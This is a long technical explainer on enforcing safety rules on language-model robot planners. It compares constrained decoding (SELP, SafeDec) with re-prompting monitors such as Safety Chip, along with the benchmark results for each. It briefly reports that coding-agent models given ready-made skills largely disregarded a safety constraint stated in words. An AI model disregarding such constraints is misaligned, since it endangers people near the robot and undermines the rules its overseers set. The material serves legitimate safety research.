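SELP, Meta-Ctrl and the backtracking version of Agent-C all have to run inside the software that samples tokens. Anyone who runs an open model can change that software. Yidou-Weng and colleagues, for example, adapted Meta-Ctrl to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B with about 40 changed lines of code for each. The provider of a closed model runs the sampling software itself, and customers can influence it only through the settings that the provider offers. Three kinds of setting matter here:

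| Setting | Effect | Use for enforcing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Returns the probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Shows what the model preferred, but can't change it |
| Logit bias | Adds a chosen number to the logits of particular tokens | Can effectively ban an action whose name is a single token |
| Schema or grammar | Restricts the answer to a format that the customer supplies | Can restrict the answer to a list of permitted actions |

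Logit bias would be enough for a rough version of SELP. After a rejection, the program could call the model again with a large negative bias on landmark A. Longer names can share tokens, so a bias against "kitchen knife" may also suppress "kitchen towel".

Providers have withdrawn much of this access from their newer models. In August 2025, documentation from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, listed log probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models. A discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that rejects requests for log probabilities throughout the GPT-5 series. The reference page for OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support for its settings varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. The vendor EvoLink reports that requests for log probabilities still fail on GPT-6 Astra.

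Schemas are now the more useful option. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts token sampling so that Claude's tool calls match a JSON schema, and its *Structured outputs* describes the same kind of guarantee for ordinary answers. Microsoft's page also mentions custom tools for OpenAI's models that can follow a grammar. In each case the customer supplies the schema or grammar, and the provider masks tokens without revealing any probabilities.

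A robot's monitor could use such a schema to enforce a rule during generation. Before each step, it would check each possible action against the automaton and list only the permitted ones in the schema. Under the two room rules, the first list would contain the kitchen and the bedroom. After a visit to the bedroom, the monitor would add the living room, and after a visit to the living room, it would add the bathroom. The model would have to choose from the current list, so it could not propose a forbidden room.

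This is stricter than SELP's loop, because the monitor has to check every action beforehand. It could also be slow if the list changes often. Seven Mental, a digest of Anthropic's documentation, reports a delay the first time a customer uses a new schema. The monitor could prepare the lists for the room rules in advance, since there are only three, one for each live state, but a home with 105 objects and many duties would need far more lists.

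A grammar could in principle cover the whole plan, since any finite automaton can be rewritten as a grammar. The model would then write all the actions in one answer, and the provider's software would enforce their order. This would work only if each action's effects were predictable before the robot moved. Automata as large as those of Wu and colleagues might also exceed the limits of a commercial interface.

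### Models that reason before they answer

SELP's planner writes "Goto" and then immediately names a place, so its probabilities reflect a choice it hasn't yet made. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning first, and some don't let customers turn this off. The reasoning settings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, run from "low" to "max".

A mask normally applies only to the answer that follows the model's reasoning. According to Seven Mental, Claude's output grammar leaves its reasoning unconstrained. Extending the mask to the reasoning would make little sense, because a model can't reason about a rule involving the bathroom without writing the word "bathroom".

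The model's reasoning may largely determine its choice before the answer begins. If the reasoning ends with a plan to go straight to the bathroom, the model might give the bathroom a probability of 99%, the kitchen 0.6% and the bedroom 0.4%. If the decoder then removes the bathroom, the kitchen rises to 60% and the bedroom to 40%. The robot will follow the rule, but it will take an action that the model had given a probability of less than 1%, and its prompt will still contain the plan to go to the bathroom.

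One solution is to put the permitted actions in the prompt before the reasoning begins and use the mask only to catch mistakes. The model can then plan a route through the bedroom instead of being forced into one at the last moment. The monitor could also discard the reasoning after a rejection, explain the rejection to the model, and let it reason again, as in re-prompting.

With an open model, $Z$ could help the program decide between these responses. Lipkin and colleagues use a low value of $Z$ as a sign that only improbable continuations remain. In the landmark example $Z$ is 0.25, so the model had already given the permitted places a reasonable share of its probability. In the bathroom example it is 0.01, which would be a good reason to call the planner again instead of sampling from what is left. A program that uses a closed model can't make this check if the provider hides the probabilities.

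## What does masking actions do to the rest of the plan?

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted actions at each step, but it can change the relative probabilities of whole plans. An unconstrained model may write two permitted plans equally often, while a masked decoder produces one of them nine times as often as the other.

Suppose a robot has to open a parcel under the rule "never pick up a knife". The model's first action is "walk to kitchen" with probability 0.9 and "walk to office" with probability 0.1. In the kitchen, it picks up a knife with probability 0.9 and a spoon with probability 0.1. In the office, it picks up scissors with probability 0.9 and a craft knife with probability 0.1. So 10% of the kitchen plans obey the rule, compared with 90% of the office plans.

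The rule allows both rooms, and both lead to live states, so the mask removes nothing at the first step. The robot still goes to the kitchen 90% of the time. There, the decoder blocks the knife, which raises the spoon's probability from 0.1 to 1, so the robot tries to open the parcel with the spoon.

Now suppose the model writes 100 complete plans and a program discards those that break the rule. On average, it discards 81 plans that use the kitchen knife and one that uses the craft knife. That leaves nine plans that use the spoon and nine that use the scissors, so half of the remaining plans start in the office.

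| Plan | Model alone | Step-by-step masking | Discarding unlawful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, knife | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen, spoon | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Office, scissors | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Office, craft knife | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the result of exact conditioning. If $\pi$ is the model's probability for a whole plan, the target distribution is

$$Q(\text{plan}) = \frac{\pi(\text{plan}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{plan obeys the rule}]}{\sum_{\text{plan}'} \pi(\text{plan}') \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{plan}' \text{ obeys the rule}]}.$$

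The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the plan obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Exact conditioning rescales probabilities once, over complete plans, whereas masking rescales them after every choice. Masking multiplies the spoon's probability by 10 in the kitchen, but the scissors' probability by only 1.1 in the office. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula for how these unequal factors change the odds between two valid outputs.

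Masking can leave a robot with a plan that is legal but unlikely to succeed. A plan's probability is not an estimate of its success, but a model that has learned from sensible plans usually gives poor ones a low probability. The masked robot takes the model's most probable first step, which leads to a state where the most probable second step is forbidden, so it has to choose from the remaining steps. At temperature zero, it ends up with the spoon every time. SELP's loop has the same bias because it resamples only the current step after a rejection.

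The gap between masking and exact conditioning can be larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes five binary digits at random under a rule that allows only 00000 and strings starting with 1. Seventeen strings are valid, so exact conditioning gives 00000 a probability of 1/17. Masking gives it 1/2, because the model writes 0 first half the time and the mask then forces every remaining digit to be 0.

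### Weighting an action by what may follow

Exact conditioning can also work one action at a time, if the decoder knows how likely the model is to obey the rule after each action. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls this the survival probability, $h$, and proves that the correct probability for the next choice is

$$p(a \mid \text{rule kept}) = p(a) \cdot \frac{h(\text{after } a)}{h(\text{now})}.$$

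Before the robot moves, $h$ is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The kitchen's corrected probability is therefore 0.9 × 0.1/0.18 = 0.5, as in the table. The dead-state test is much cruder because it checks only whether there is a continuation that satisfies the rule. It treats a room where the model would satisfy the rule one time in ten the same as one where it would do so nine times in ten.

Calculating $h$ is difficult because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Meta-Ctrl estimates it with a small statistical model, as the previous section described. Discarding whole plans avoids the calculation and samples from the exact target, but it can be slow. The parcel robot would need to generate 1/0.18, or about 5.6, plans on average to get one it could keep. In an example from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), only two of 500 outputs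 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model satisfied the constraint. The method also requires a complete plan before the robot moves, because the robot can't undo movements it has already made.

Özgü and colleagues developed an approximation for code and database queries that takes less computation. They had a language model write 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and recorded the state of the checking program at every token. Then they trained a small model to predict from that state and the next token whether the finished output would be valid. During generation, their system multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction.

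On 12 of 14 grammars for small logical formulas, a simple logistic regression brought the outputs closer to the target than masking did. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for a method that corrects itself by repeated sampling. It also improved on masking in three of four database queries. A robot planner could make the same kind of prediction from the automaton's state, although it would probably also need the task and the robot's location as inputs.

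### SafeDec: masking a robot's movements

SafeDec applies decoding-time enforcement to movements instead of named actions. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) described it in *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models*, which later appeared at ICML 2026. They tested it on three navigation policies, SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer. Each is a transformer that takes camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug". At every step it assigns a logit to each of a few movements, such as rolling forward or turning in place.

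SafeDec intervenes between the logits and the choice:

1. A simple motion model, which treats the robot as a point with a heading, predicts where each movement would take it.
2. A program checks each predicted position against rules in STL, the logic for measured quantities.
3. The decoder changes the logits according to the result.
4. The policy samples a movement from the new probabilities.

In the hard variant, the decoder masks any movement that would break a rule. The soft variant uses STL's robustness score, $r$, which is positive when a movement keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. The new logit is

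$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha r_i},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply the bonus grows with the score and $\beta$ controls its size. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 10, and the score is a distance in meters. A movement that stops 10 centimeters outside a forbidden zone gets a bonus of 11.05, and one that ends 10 centimeters inside gets 9.05. The difference of 2 multiplies the odds in favor of the safe movement by about 7.4. If the policy had preferred the unsafe movement by 20 to 1, it would still prefer it by almost 3 to 1.

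Kapoor and colleagues deliberately made the soft variant lenient because the motion model is only approximate. A movement that seems slightly unsafe may be fine in reality, and a hard mask would remove it.

Both variants were compared with the unconstrained policies and with a filter that replaces any movement that would break a rule with a fixed fallback action, such as turning in place. The rules required the robot to avoid certain zones, follow a set order, or not return to a place. Each pair of figures below gives the percentage of episodes that kept the rule, then the percentage that completed the task, across 200 simulated episodes.

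| Rule | Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid zones | Unconstrained | 72.0 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82.0 | 77.0 / 82.5 |
| | Fixed fallback | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 75.5 |
| | Hard masking | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 100 / 78.5 |
| | Soft variant | 93.0 / 76.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
| Keep the order | Unconstrained | 76.0 / 80.0 | 72.0 / 80.5 | 71.0 / 81.5 |
| | Fixed fallback | 100 / 69.0 | 100 / 70.0 | 100 / 67.5 |
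| | Hard masking | 100 / 70.5 | 100 / 73.0 | 100 / 72.5 |
| | Soft variant | 91.0 / 75.0 | 89.0 / 79.5 | 95.0 / 78.0 |
| No return | Unconstrained | 84.0 / 79.5 | 82.0 / 81.0 | 82.0 / 79.0 |
| | Fixed fallback | 100 / 68.5 | 100 / 74.0 | 100 / 66.5 |
| | Hard masking | 100 / 71.0 | 100 / 76.5 | 100 / 69.5 |
| | Soft variant | 96.0 / 77.5 | 96.0 / 80.0 | 94.0 / 74.0 |

Hard masking completed more tasks than the fixed fallback in all nine combinations, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points and 2.6 on average. The paper's text and the ICML poster, *SafeDec*, both give the maximum as 3 points, but PoliFormer gained 5 under the ordering rule. With 200 episodes, half a point is one episode, so the consistency across combinations is better evidence than any one difference. Using the policy's second-ranked action evidently works better than a preset movement, though not by much.

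The soft variant completed more tasks than hard masking in every combination, but it broke the rule in 4% to 17% of runs. That failure rate might be acceptable for a preference, such as keeping off the carpet, but the soft variant would be a poor way to keep a robot out of a stairwell.

The soft variant doesn't always preserve task success better than hard masking. In a separate test with fragile and dangerous objects, Flare completed 82% of its tasks unconstrained, 84% with hard masking and 79% with the soft variant, which also left more violations than hard masking did. With SafeVLA, a policy already trained to avoid unsafe behavior, the soft variant showed its usual trade-off of higher task success but more violations. Hard masking reduced the safety cost, a measure of violations, from 0.205 to 0.015 and the success rate from 86.5% to 82.0%. The soft variant reduced the cost to 0.060 and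 the success rate to 86.0%.

The best value of $\beta$ depended on the policy. For PoliFormer, raising it to 10 improved both rule-keeping and success, but higher values improved rule-keeping and reduced success. Flare's success fell as soon as $\beta$ increased.

Kapoor and colleagues also added random errors to the robot's motion, of 1 centimeter per forward step (about 5% of a normal step) and 1 degree per turn (about 3% of a normal turn). Both variants followed the rules only slightly less well with these errors. This may not hold for larger errors, such as those from a wheel slipping on a wet floor, and SafeDec still needs an accurate estimate of where the robot is.

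### What counts as a lost task?

Kapoor and colleagues name the exact target distribution as their ideal, but hard masking doesn't sample from it because the mask rescales the remaining probabilities at each step, as in the parcel example. The drop in success can't be attributed to this distortion alone, because they didn't measure how far the resulting paths were from the target distribution, and a path around a forbidden zone may itself be harder.

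Some of the drop in completion comes from tasks that the unconstrained policy completed by breaking a rule. Without constraints, SPOC completed 82.5% of its tasks under the zone rule but kept the rule in only 72.0% of runs, so at most 72.0% of runs did both. With hard masking, 72.5% did. The ten points that SPOC appears to lose are tasks it had completed by driving through a forbidden zone. In five of the nine combinations, hard masking produced more rule-abiding completions than the unconstrained policy could have. The figures for the other four are not enough to tell whether masking produced more.

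A theorem in *Constrained Decoding* explains why masking should do well on this measure. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted choices at step $t$, masking changes the probability of a lawful output to

$$P'(\text{output}) = \frac{P(\text{output})}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}.$$

No $Z_t$ can exceed 1, so masking never makes a lawful plan less likely than it would be with no constraint, although it raises the probability of some lawful plans far more than others. In the parcel example, the plan with the scissors rises from 0.09 to 0.10. The guarantee assumes that the prompt stays the same and that the mask never blocks an action that a lawful plan needs.

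The same study tested eleven open models on word puzzles and mathematics and found that masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and answer format stayed the same. It attributes most of the harm reported in earlier research to differences in prompts. Ruling out invalid answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Constraints on the reasoning itself had mixed effects. Forcing a model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

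Robot rules can resemble either kind of constraint. "Never pick up the phone" rules out a bad outcome, while "living room before bathroom" sets part of the route. The theorem covers both, but it only compares masking with no enforcement, so it doesn't show that masking finds the best plan that follows the rules.

### The smallest change to each choice

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, set out to change a policy's choices as little as possible. At each step, they look for new probabilities $\pi'$ that allow only acceptable movements and stay as close as possible to the original probabilities $\pi$. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

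$$D(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi'(a) \log \frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The solution turns out to be ordinary masking, which is therefore already the smallest possible change to a single choice.

Masking makes the smallest possible change at each step, but this can change the whole plan more than necessary. In the parcel example, the divergence between the masked plans and the model's original plans is 0.9 log(0.90/0.09) + 0.1 log(0.10/0.09), or about 2.08, compared with log(0.50/0.09), or about 1.71, for the exact target. The masked plans diverge more because masking changes nothing at the first step and then has to change a great deal at the second.

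Yüksel and Aksaray extend masking by looking further ahead to decide which movements are acceptable. SafeDec predicts only one movement ahead. That is enough to keep the robot out of a forbidden zone, which it can only enter by a particular movement, but not to make it meet a deadline. If the robot must reach a charger within 60 steps, no single movement breaks the rule until the robot can no longer get there in time.

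They therefore train a second controller only to satisfy the rule. Before each step, the program simulates every possible movement followed by that controller's actions up to the deadline, and accepts the movement if the rule ends up satisfied. When the robot is far from the charger and time is short, only movements toward the charger are accepted. The rule is certain to hold if the controller can satisfy it from the start and the simulation matches the real robot exactly.

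In one simulated house, they asked each policy to find a laptop while visiting three regions within 180 steps and avoiding two others. They tried two methods of training the second controller and ran each combination 200 times:

| Method | Rule kept (all policies) | SPOC found the laptop | PoliFormer found the laptop | Flare found the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 0% | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
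| Funnel-based controller | 100% | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| TGPO controller | 100% | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC lost the most. It learned only by imitating the shortest paths to objects, and Yüksel and Aksaray point out that such policies struggle in situations their examples didn't cover. Masking can therefore also damage the rest of a plan by taking the robot somewhere it would not have gone by itself, because the policy then has to choose well from there. SPOC also lost the most under SafeDec's zone rule, 10 points against 4 for PoliFormer and 1 for Flare, although the pattern didn't hold for the no-return rule.

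The two controllers enforced the rule equally well, but SPOC's success rate at finding the laptop was 12.5 points lower with the TGPO controller. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that this controller left fewer movements acceptable. The mask blocks a movement if the controller in use couldn't satisfy the rule afterward, even if a better one could, so a weak controller makes the mask stricter than the rule.

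### Safe moves that lead nowhere

Exact conditioning on the rule still has a gap, because a lawful plan may not finish the task. Half of the parcel robot's plans under the target use a spoon. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, therefore condition on safe completion. In its simplest form, their rule for the next action is

$$q(a) \propto \pi(a) \cdot P(\text{task completed safely} \mid a).$$

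If the spoon opens one parcel in ten and the scissors open nine in ten, the kitchen plan has a weight of 0.09 × 0.1 and the office plan 0.09 × 0.9. The robot should then start in the office 90% of the time, exactly reversing the model's original preference.

Nguyen and colleagues call an action a "safe dead end" if the policy has no chance of finishing safely after taking it. This differs from a dead state in the automaton, which no planner could escape, because a different policy might well finish safely after the same action.

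One study tested an adapted version of SafeDec's soft variant on simulated tasks that involved finding, picking up and fetching objects. Across six combinations of task and policy, it reduced the safety cost by 36% to 88%, but success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. On the fetching task with the standard policy, success fell from 48.8% to 30.8%. Episodes also became shorter, and part of the safety gain probably came from robots stopping early and having less time to hit anything. SafeDec's own tests showed much smaller drops in success, but the tasks, rules and implementation were different.

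Calculating the exact chance of safe completion is impractical, so Nguyen and colleagues use a rough approximation. Their system usually follows the policy, overriding it mainly when the policy is about to repeat a movement that has just failed or caused a collision. It then ranks alternatives by the policy's preference, the immediate risk and an estimate of what would still be possible after each movement. This reduced safety cost by 2% to 58% and kept success within 2.5 points of the original policy's.

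The estimate of future possibilities contributed less than the theory might suggest. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only this estimate, average cost rose in four of the six combinations, but success on one task improved by three points. A more direct test simulated four possible futures for each of up to three movements, once per episode. Safe completions rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, or four more runs out of 172. Looking ahead seems to help, but versions that use little compute have so far brought small gains.

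### Does re-prompting avoid the problem?

Safety Chip also judges one action at a time. If its planner had the same preferences as the parcel robot, it would choose "walk to kitchen" 90% of the time, and the monitor would allow it, just as a mask would. But when the planner tries to pick up the knife, it receives an error message explaining that the rule forbids knives, and it can respond by walking to the office for the scissors. A masked model can also leave the kitchen, but its prompt contains no new reason to do so.

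This advantage depends on the explanation. Without one, the result depends on how far back the planner goes after a rejection. If the monitor rejected the knife and the planner sampled another action from the same prompt, the accepted actions would have the same probabilities as with a mask. If the planner sampled a whole new plan instead, the accepted plans would match the target exactly.

Masking preserves the model's original proportions between permitted actions, and exact conditioning preserves them between plans that obey the rules. Re-prompting with a message does neither, because the new prompt produces new probabilities that have no fixed relation to the old ones. The message about knives might lead the model to better plans, but it might also make the model less likely to use scissors, which the rule allows. Since error messages stay in Safety Chip's prompt, this effect could last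 for the rest of the plan. A correction can also change more than it needs to, as in the example of the two trucks.

Yang and colleagues didn't measure this kind of distortion, and the solved examples in their prompts would have helped to hide it.

Text in a prompt can also have too little influence on a plan. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) tested language models that controlled a robot under a safety constraint stated only in words. Giving them ready-made skills raised task success without making them safer, and GPT-6 Astra with those skills was the least safe combination in the comparison. The models tended to respect the constraint mainly when they had no ready-made solution. A model that has a familiar plan can disregard an error message for the same reason.

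Putting the rules in the prompt from the start reduces the distortion from masking, because the model can then avoid the kitchen. Suppose the rules make the model obey 90% of the time after going to the kitchen and always after going to the office. If it still goes to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and the office with probability 0.1, the target probability for the kitchen is 0.81/0.91, or 89%, and masking gives 90%. The average distortion could be about this small for a planner that follows written rules as well as GPT-5.5 did in the tests by Zhan and colleagues. It would be much larger in any task where the model's most likely first step usually leads to a violation.

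## Which approach did better on the same tasks?

Constrained decoding did better when Wu and colleagues compared SELP with Safety Chip on 1,000 robot-planning tasks. SELP's plans were safe more often and took less time to produce and carry out. But SELP's planner had trained on tens of thousands of similar tasks, while Safety Chip used GPT-4 without extra training. Without that training, SELP was safer on only one of the two sets of tasks.

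### Drones and blocks

Wu and colleagues built two new datasets because they found the existing ones too simple or too close to household routines covered by a model's common-sense knowledge. In DroneNav, a drone has to visit several rooms in a twelve-room building, in any order that the rules allow. In TabletopManip, a robot arm moves colored blocks from racks into boxes, also under rules about the order. Each task has one to five rules and more than one valid plan.

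In one example, a drone must visit every room on the second and fourth floors. Under one rule, it can't visit the black room until it has visited the orange room. Under another, it can visit the purple room or the blue room after the green room, but not both. Without a monitor, GPT-4 wrote a plan of eight visits that broke both rules.

The formulas are much more complex than those in earlier datasets. Drawn as trees that show how their parts nest, they are nearly seven levels deep on average and 11 to 12 branches wide, compared with about three and a half levels deep and two branches wide in the earlier datasets.

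The test had 500 tasks per dataset, spread over 100 layouts that SELP had not seen in training. Wu and colleagues measured four things:

- **Safety rate:** the share of tasks for which the plan satisfied the whole specification, so it had to complete the task and keep every rule.
- **Completion rate:** the share of tasks that the plan completed, whether or not it kept the rules.
- **Execution time:** the number of simulated time steps needed to carry out a plan, averaged over safe plans only.
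- **Planning time:** the average number of seconds needed to produce a plan.

| Dataset | Method | Safety rate | Completion rate | Execution time (steps) | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 78.2% | 725.4 | 2.2 |
| Drone | Safety Chip | 84.4% | 91.8% | 771.5 | 28.1 |
| Drone | Brute-force search | 84.6% | 84.6% | 762.3 | 140.7 |
| Drone | SELP | 95.2% | 100% | 581.9 | 6.4 |
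| Tabletop | GPT-4 alone | 30.8% | 66.0% | 877.5 | 4.1 |
| Tabletop | Safety Chip | 73.2% | 86.2% | 819.7 | 52.3 |
| Tabletop | Brute-force search | 74.0% | 74.0% | 930.0 | 138.5 |
| Tabletop | SELP | 93.6% | 99.4% | 805.2 | 7.6 |

SELP's safety rate was 10.8 points higher than Safety Chip's on the drone tasks and 20.4 points higher on the tabletop tasks. Wu and colleagues also found that SELP's lead over the other planners grew with the number of rules. SELP's safe drone plans took about 25% less time to carry out than Safety Chip's, but on the tabletop tasks the difference was only 2%.

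Brute-force search searches the automaton for a plan that obeys the rules, without using a language model. It was about as safe as Safety Chip and failed only when it ran out of time. But this is a weak version of search. The program was probably listing whole sequences of actions, whereas a standard search that visits each of an automaton's 350 or so states once should finish in well under a second. The results therefore don't show that a language model is better than search at tasks like these once the rules are in a formula.

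### Why Safety Chip scored 84.4% instead of 100%

Yang and colleagues reported a 100% safety rate with expert-checked formulas, but they counted only broken rules as unsafe. Wu and colleagues also counted unfinished tasks, so only their definition would class a robot as unsafe for stopping mid-task to avoid breaking a rule.

In the SELP comparison, every safe plan is also complete, so the completion rate minus the safety rate is the share of plans that finished the task but broke a rule.

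| Dataset | Method | Completed within the rules | Completed but broke a rule | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 40.6% | 21.8% |
| Drone | Safety Chip | 84.4% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Drone | SELP | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Tabletop | GPT-4 alone | 30.8% | 35.2% | 34.0% |
| Tabletop | Safety Chip | 73.2% | 13.0% | 13.8% |
| Tabletop | SELP | 93.6% | 5.8% | 0.6% |

The change of definition can explain at most about half of Safety Chip's drop. If none of its unfinished plans broke a rule, its safety rate under the older definition would have been 92.6% on the drone tasks and 87.0% on the tabletop tasks. The rest of the drop comes from 37 drone plans and 65 tabletop plans that finished the task but broke a rule.

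A monitor with correct formulas should have rejected those plans. Wu and colleagues say that Safety Chip turns the English into LTL, but they don't say which translator it used or whether anyone checked the formulas. Yang and colleagues had measured safety rates of 84% and 94% on their household tasks with unchecked formulas, so poor translations could account for much of the problem.

They may not be the only cause. SELP completed 24 drone tasks with plans that broke a rule. Its translator got 98.0% of the drone formulas right, so if that figure comes from the same 500 tasks, wrong formulas could explain at most ten of the 24. Another possible cause is SELP's weak acceptance condition, which can miss duties still unmet when the plan ends. If the version of Safety Chip in this comparison had the same gap, it would have missed some violations that the original would have caught.

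Safety Chip's planning problem was also harder here than in VirtualHome. The planner had to find an order of visits that satisfied up to five rules at once, whereas in VirtualHome a solved example in the prompt gave GPT-4 the right actions.

The neutral room names may also have made Safety Chip's error messages less useful, much as disguised names did in the Blocksworld tests by Stechly and colleagues. A message about the cyan room and the orange room gives a model less useful information than one about a fridge, so Safety Chip might do relatively better in a home.

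The setup may have favored Safety Chip in one respect. Wu and colleagues say that every planner received the task description, which includes the rules in their worked example. If Safety Chip's planner had the rules from the start, the comparison tested a monitor together with a prompt that contains the rules, a combination that Yang and colleagues left out.

### How much of SELP's lead came from training?

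SELP's planner uses Llama 2, which is much weaker than GPT-4. With three sample plans in its prompt and no other help, Llama 2 produced safe plans for 5.2% of the drone tasks and 3.0% of the tabletop tasks.

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned it, training it further on examples of the task. They generated lawful plans by brute-force search, ran them in simulation and kept the fastest plan for each task, which gave them 37,079 examples for the drone and 29,037 for the tabletop. The test used new layouts but the same kinds of task as the training data.

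Fine-tuning alone, with no enforcement, raised the safety rate to 80.8% on the drone tasks and 69.6% on the tabletop tasks, both within about four points of Safety Chip. Adding constrained decoding raised the fine-tuned model's safety rate by a further 14.4 points on the drone tasks and 24.0 points on the tabletop tasks.

Applying constrained decoding first, without fine-tuning, brought Llama 2 to 77.8% and 81.4%, a gain of more than 70 points on each dataset. Whichever technique is applied first produces most of the gain, so the results can't be divided neatly into a part due to training and a part due to decoding.

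Without fine-tuning, SELP was 6.6 points behind Safety Chip on the drone tasks and 8.2 points ahead on the tabletop tasks. Each dataset had 500 tasks, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. SELP's tabletop result is impressive because its model was much weaker than GPT-4.

A fairer comparison of the two kinds of enforcement is the share of a model's failures that each one removed. For example, GPT-4 alone failed on 62.4% of the drone tasks and Safety Chip failed on 15.6%, so its re-prompting removed three quarters of the failures.

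| Model and enforcement | Drone: safety rate without and with enforcement | Drone: failures removed | Tabletop: safety rate without and with enforcement | Tabletop: failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, re-prompting | 37.6% → 84.4% | 75% | 30.8% → 73.2% | 61% |
| Llama 2, constrained decoding | 5.2% → 77.8% | 77% | 3.0% → 81.4% | 81% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2, constrained decoding | 80.8% → 95.2% | 75% | 69.6% → 93.6% | 79% |

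By this measure, the two methods were equally effective on the drone tasks, and constrained decoding was better on the tabletop tasks. The measure is rough because a weak model's failures may be easier to fix than a strong model's. GPT-4 also wrote its whole plan in one response when used alone but one action at a time with Safety Chip, and that change could have affected its success rate even without a monitor.

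Wu and colleagues also tested each fine-tuned planner on the dataset it hadn't been trained on. With constrained decoding, the safety rates were 86.6% on the drone tasks and 87.2% on the tabletop tasks. Both are higher than Safety Chip's, but the difference on the drone tasks is only 11 tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. The difference on the tabletop tasks is 70 tasks. The fine-tuned planners had still learned from thousands of plans that obeyed rules about order, while GPT-4 had no such training.

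### Limits on time and prompts

Wu and colleagues gave most methods 300 seconds for each task, but limited GPT-4 to 30 prompts instead because it was expensive. A run that reached its limit counted as neither safe nor complete. The prompt limit presumably applied to Safety Chip, because GPT-4 alone needs only one prompt to write a plan.

Safety Chip's limit of 30 prompts was probably the tighter one. GPT-4 took 2.2 seconds on average to write a whole drone plan, so 30 prompts would take about 66 seconds at that rate. A plan with eight visits needs at least eight calls to the planner, which leaves 22. If explanation calls also count toward the limit, those 22 allow 11 rejections, each with one explanation and one new attempt. Most tasks would fit within the limit, but it may have cut off some of the 41 drone tasks and 69 tabletop tasks that Safety Chip left unfinished.

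### Planning time

Safety Chip took 4.4 times as long as SELP to plan a drone task and 6.9 times as long to plan a tabletop task. These ratios partly reflect where the language models ran. GPT-4 runs on OpenAI's servers, so each call includes network delay and any wait for a free machine. Wu and colleagues could run Llama 2 themselves, but they don't say what hardware they used.

Comparing each system with its own model running without enforcement removes some of this problem. Safety Chip took about 13 times as long as GPT-4 alone on both datasets. Constrained decoding increased the fine-tuned Llama 2's time by a factor of about 2.2, from 2.9 to 6.4 seconds on the drone tasks and from 3.5 to 7.6 seconds on the tabletop tasks. Re-prompting still looks much slower, but part of the factor of 13 comes from the separate planner call for each action, which a step-by-step planner would need even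 if the monitor accepted every action.

Constrained decoding was slower with the model that had not been fine-tuned, which broke more rules. With that model, SELP took 10.1 seconds on the drone tasks and 11.9 seconds on the tabletop tasks. This is expected, since the decoder has to sample again after every rejection.

SELP's planning times probably leave out the work of translating the rules. For each command, SELP's translator writes 20 paraphrases and samples ten formulas from each, and a program then groups the 200 formulas by meaning. That would be hard to do in the 3.5 seconds that constrained decoding added to the average drone task. The translation time would matter for a robot that receives new rules with every command, as in these datasets.

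### The speed of the plans

SELP's faster plans come from fine-tuning, not from constrained decoding. Without fine-tuning, its safe drone plans took 968.0 time steps on average, compared with 771.5 for Safety Chip. Its tabletop plans were also slower, at 878.5 steps compared with Safety Chip's 819.7. An automaton checks whether a plan follows the rules but not how far the robot has to fly, while the fine-tuned model had learned from the fastest plans available.

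Constrained decoding made the fine-tuned planner's drone plans 7.6% slower, raising the average from 541.0 to 581.9 steps. Wu and colleagues think this happened because constrained decoding changed the model's probabilities, which fits the worry that masking can push a planner into legal but poor choices. But the tabletop plans became slightly faster.

Another possible explanation for the slower drone plans is that execution time is averaged over safe plans only, and constrained decoding produced 72 more of these. If the other 404 plans had stayed the same, the extra 72 would have needed to average about 811 steps to produce the observed increase. Tasks that the model fails without help may well be harder and need longer plans, so the average could have risen even if masking had made no individual plan worse. Comparing only the tasks that both versions solved would show whether masking itself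 made the plans slower.

### Both methods on one model

Wu and colleagues first posted these results in September 2024, and the comparison reflects the models of that time. Constrained decoding needs access to the sampling process, which GPT-4 didn't offer. For the same reason, *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025), a study of cooperating robots that translates English into temporal logic, reports constrained results for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, but not for GPT-4. An open model can run both methods, so Wu and colleagues could have compared them directly by also testing re-prompting on Llama 2, though a model that weak might have made little use of the explanations.

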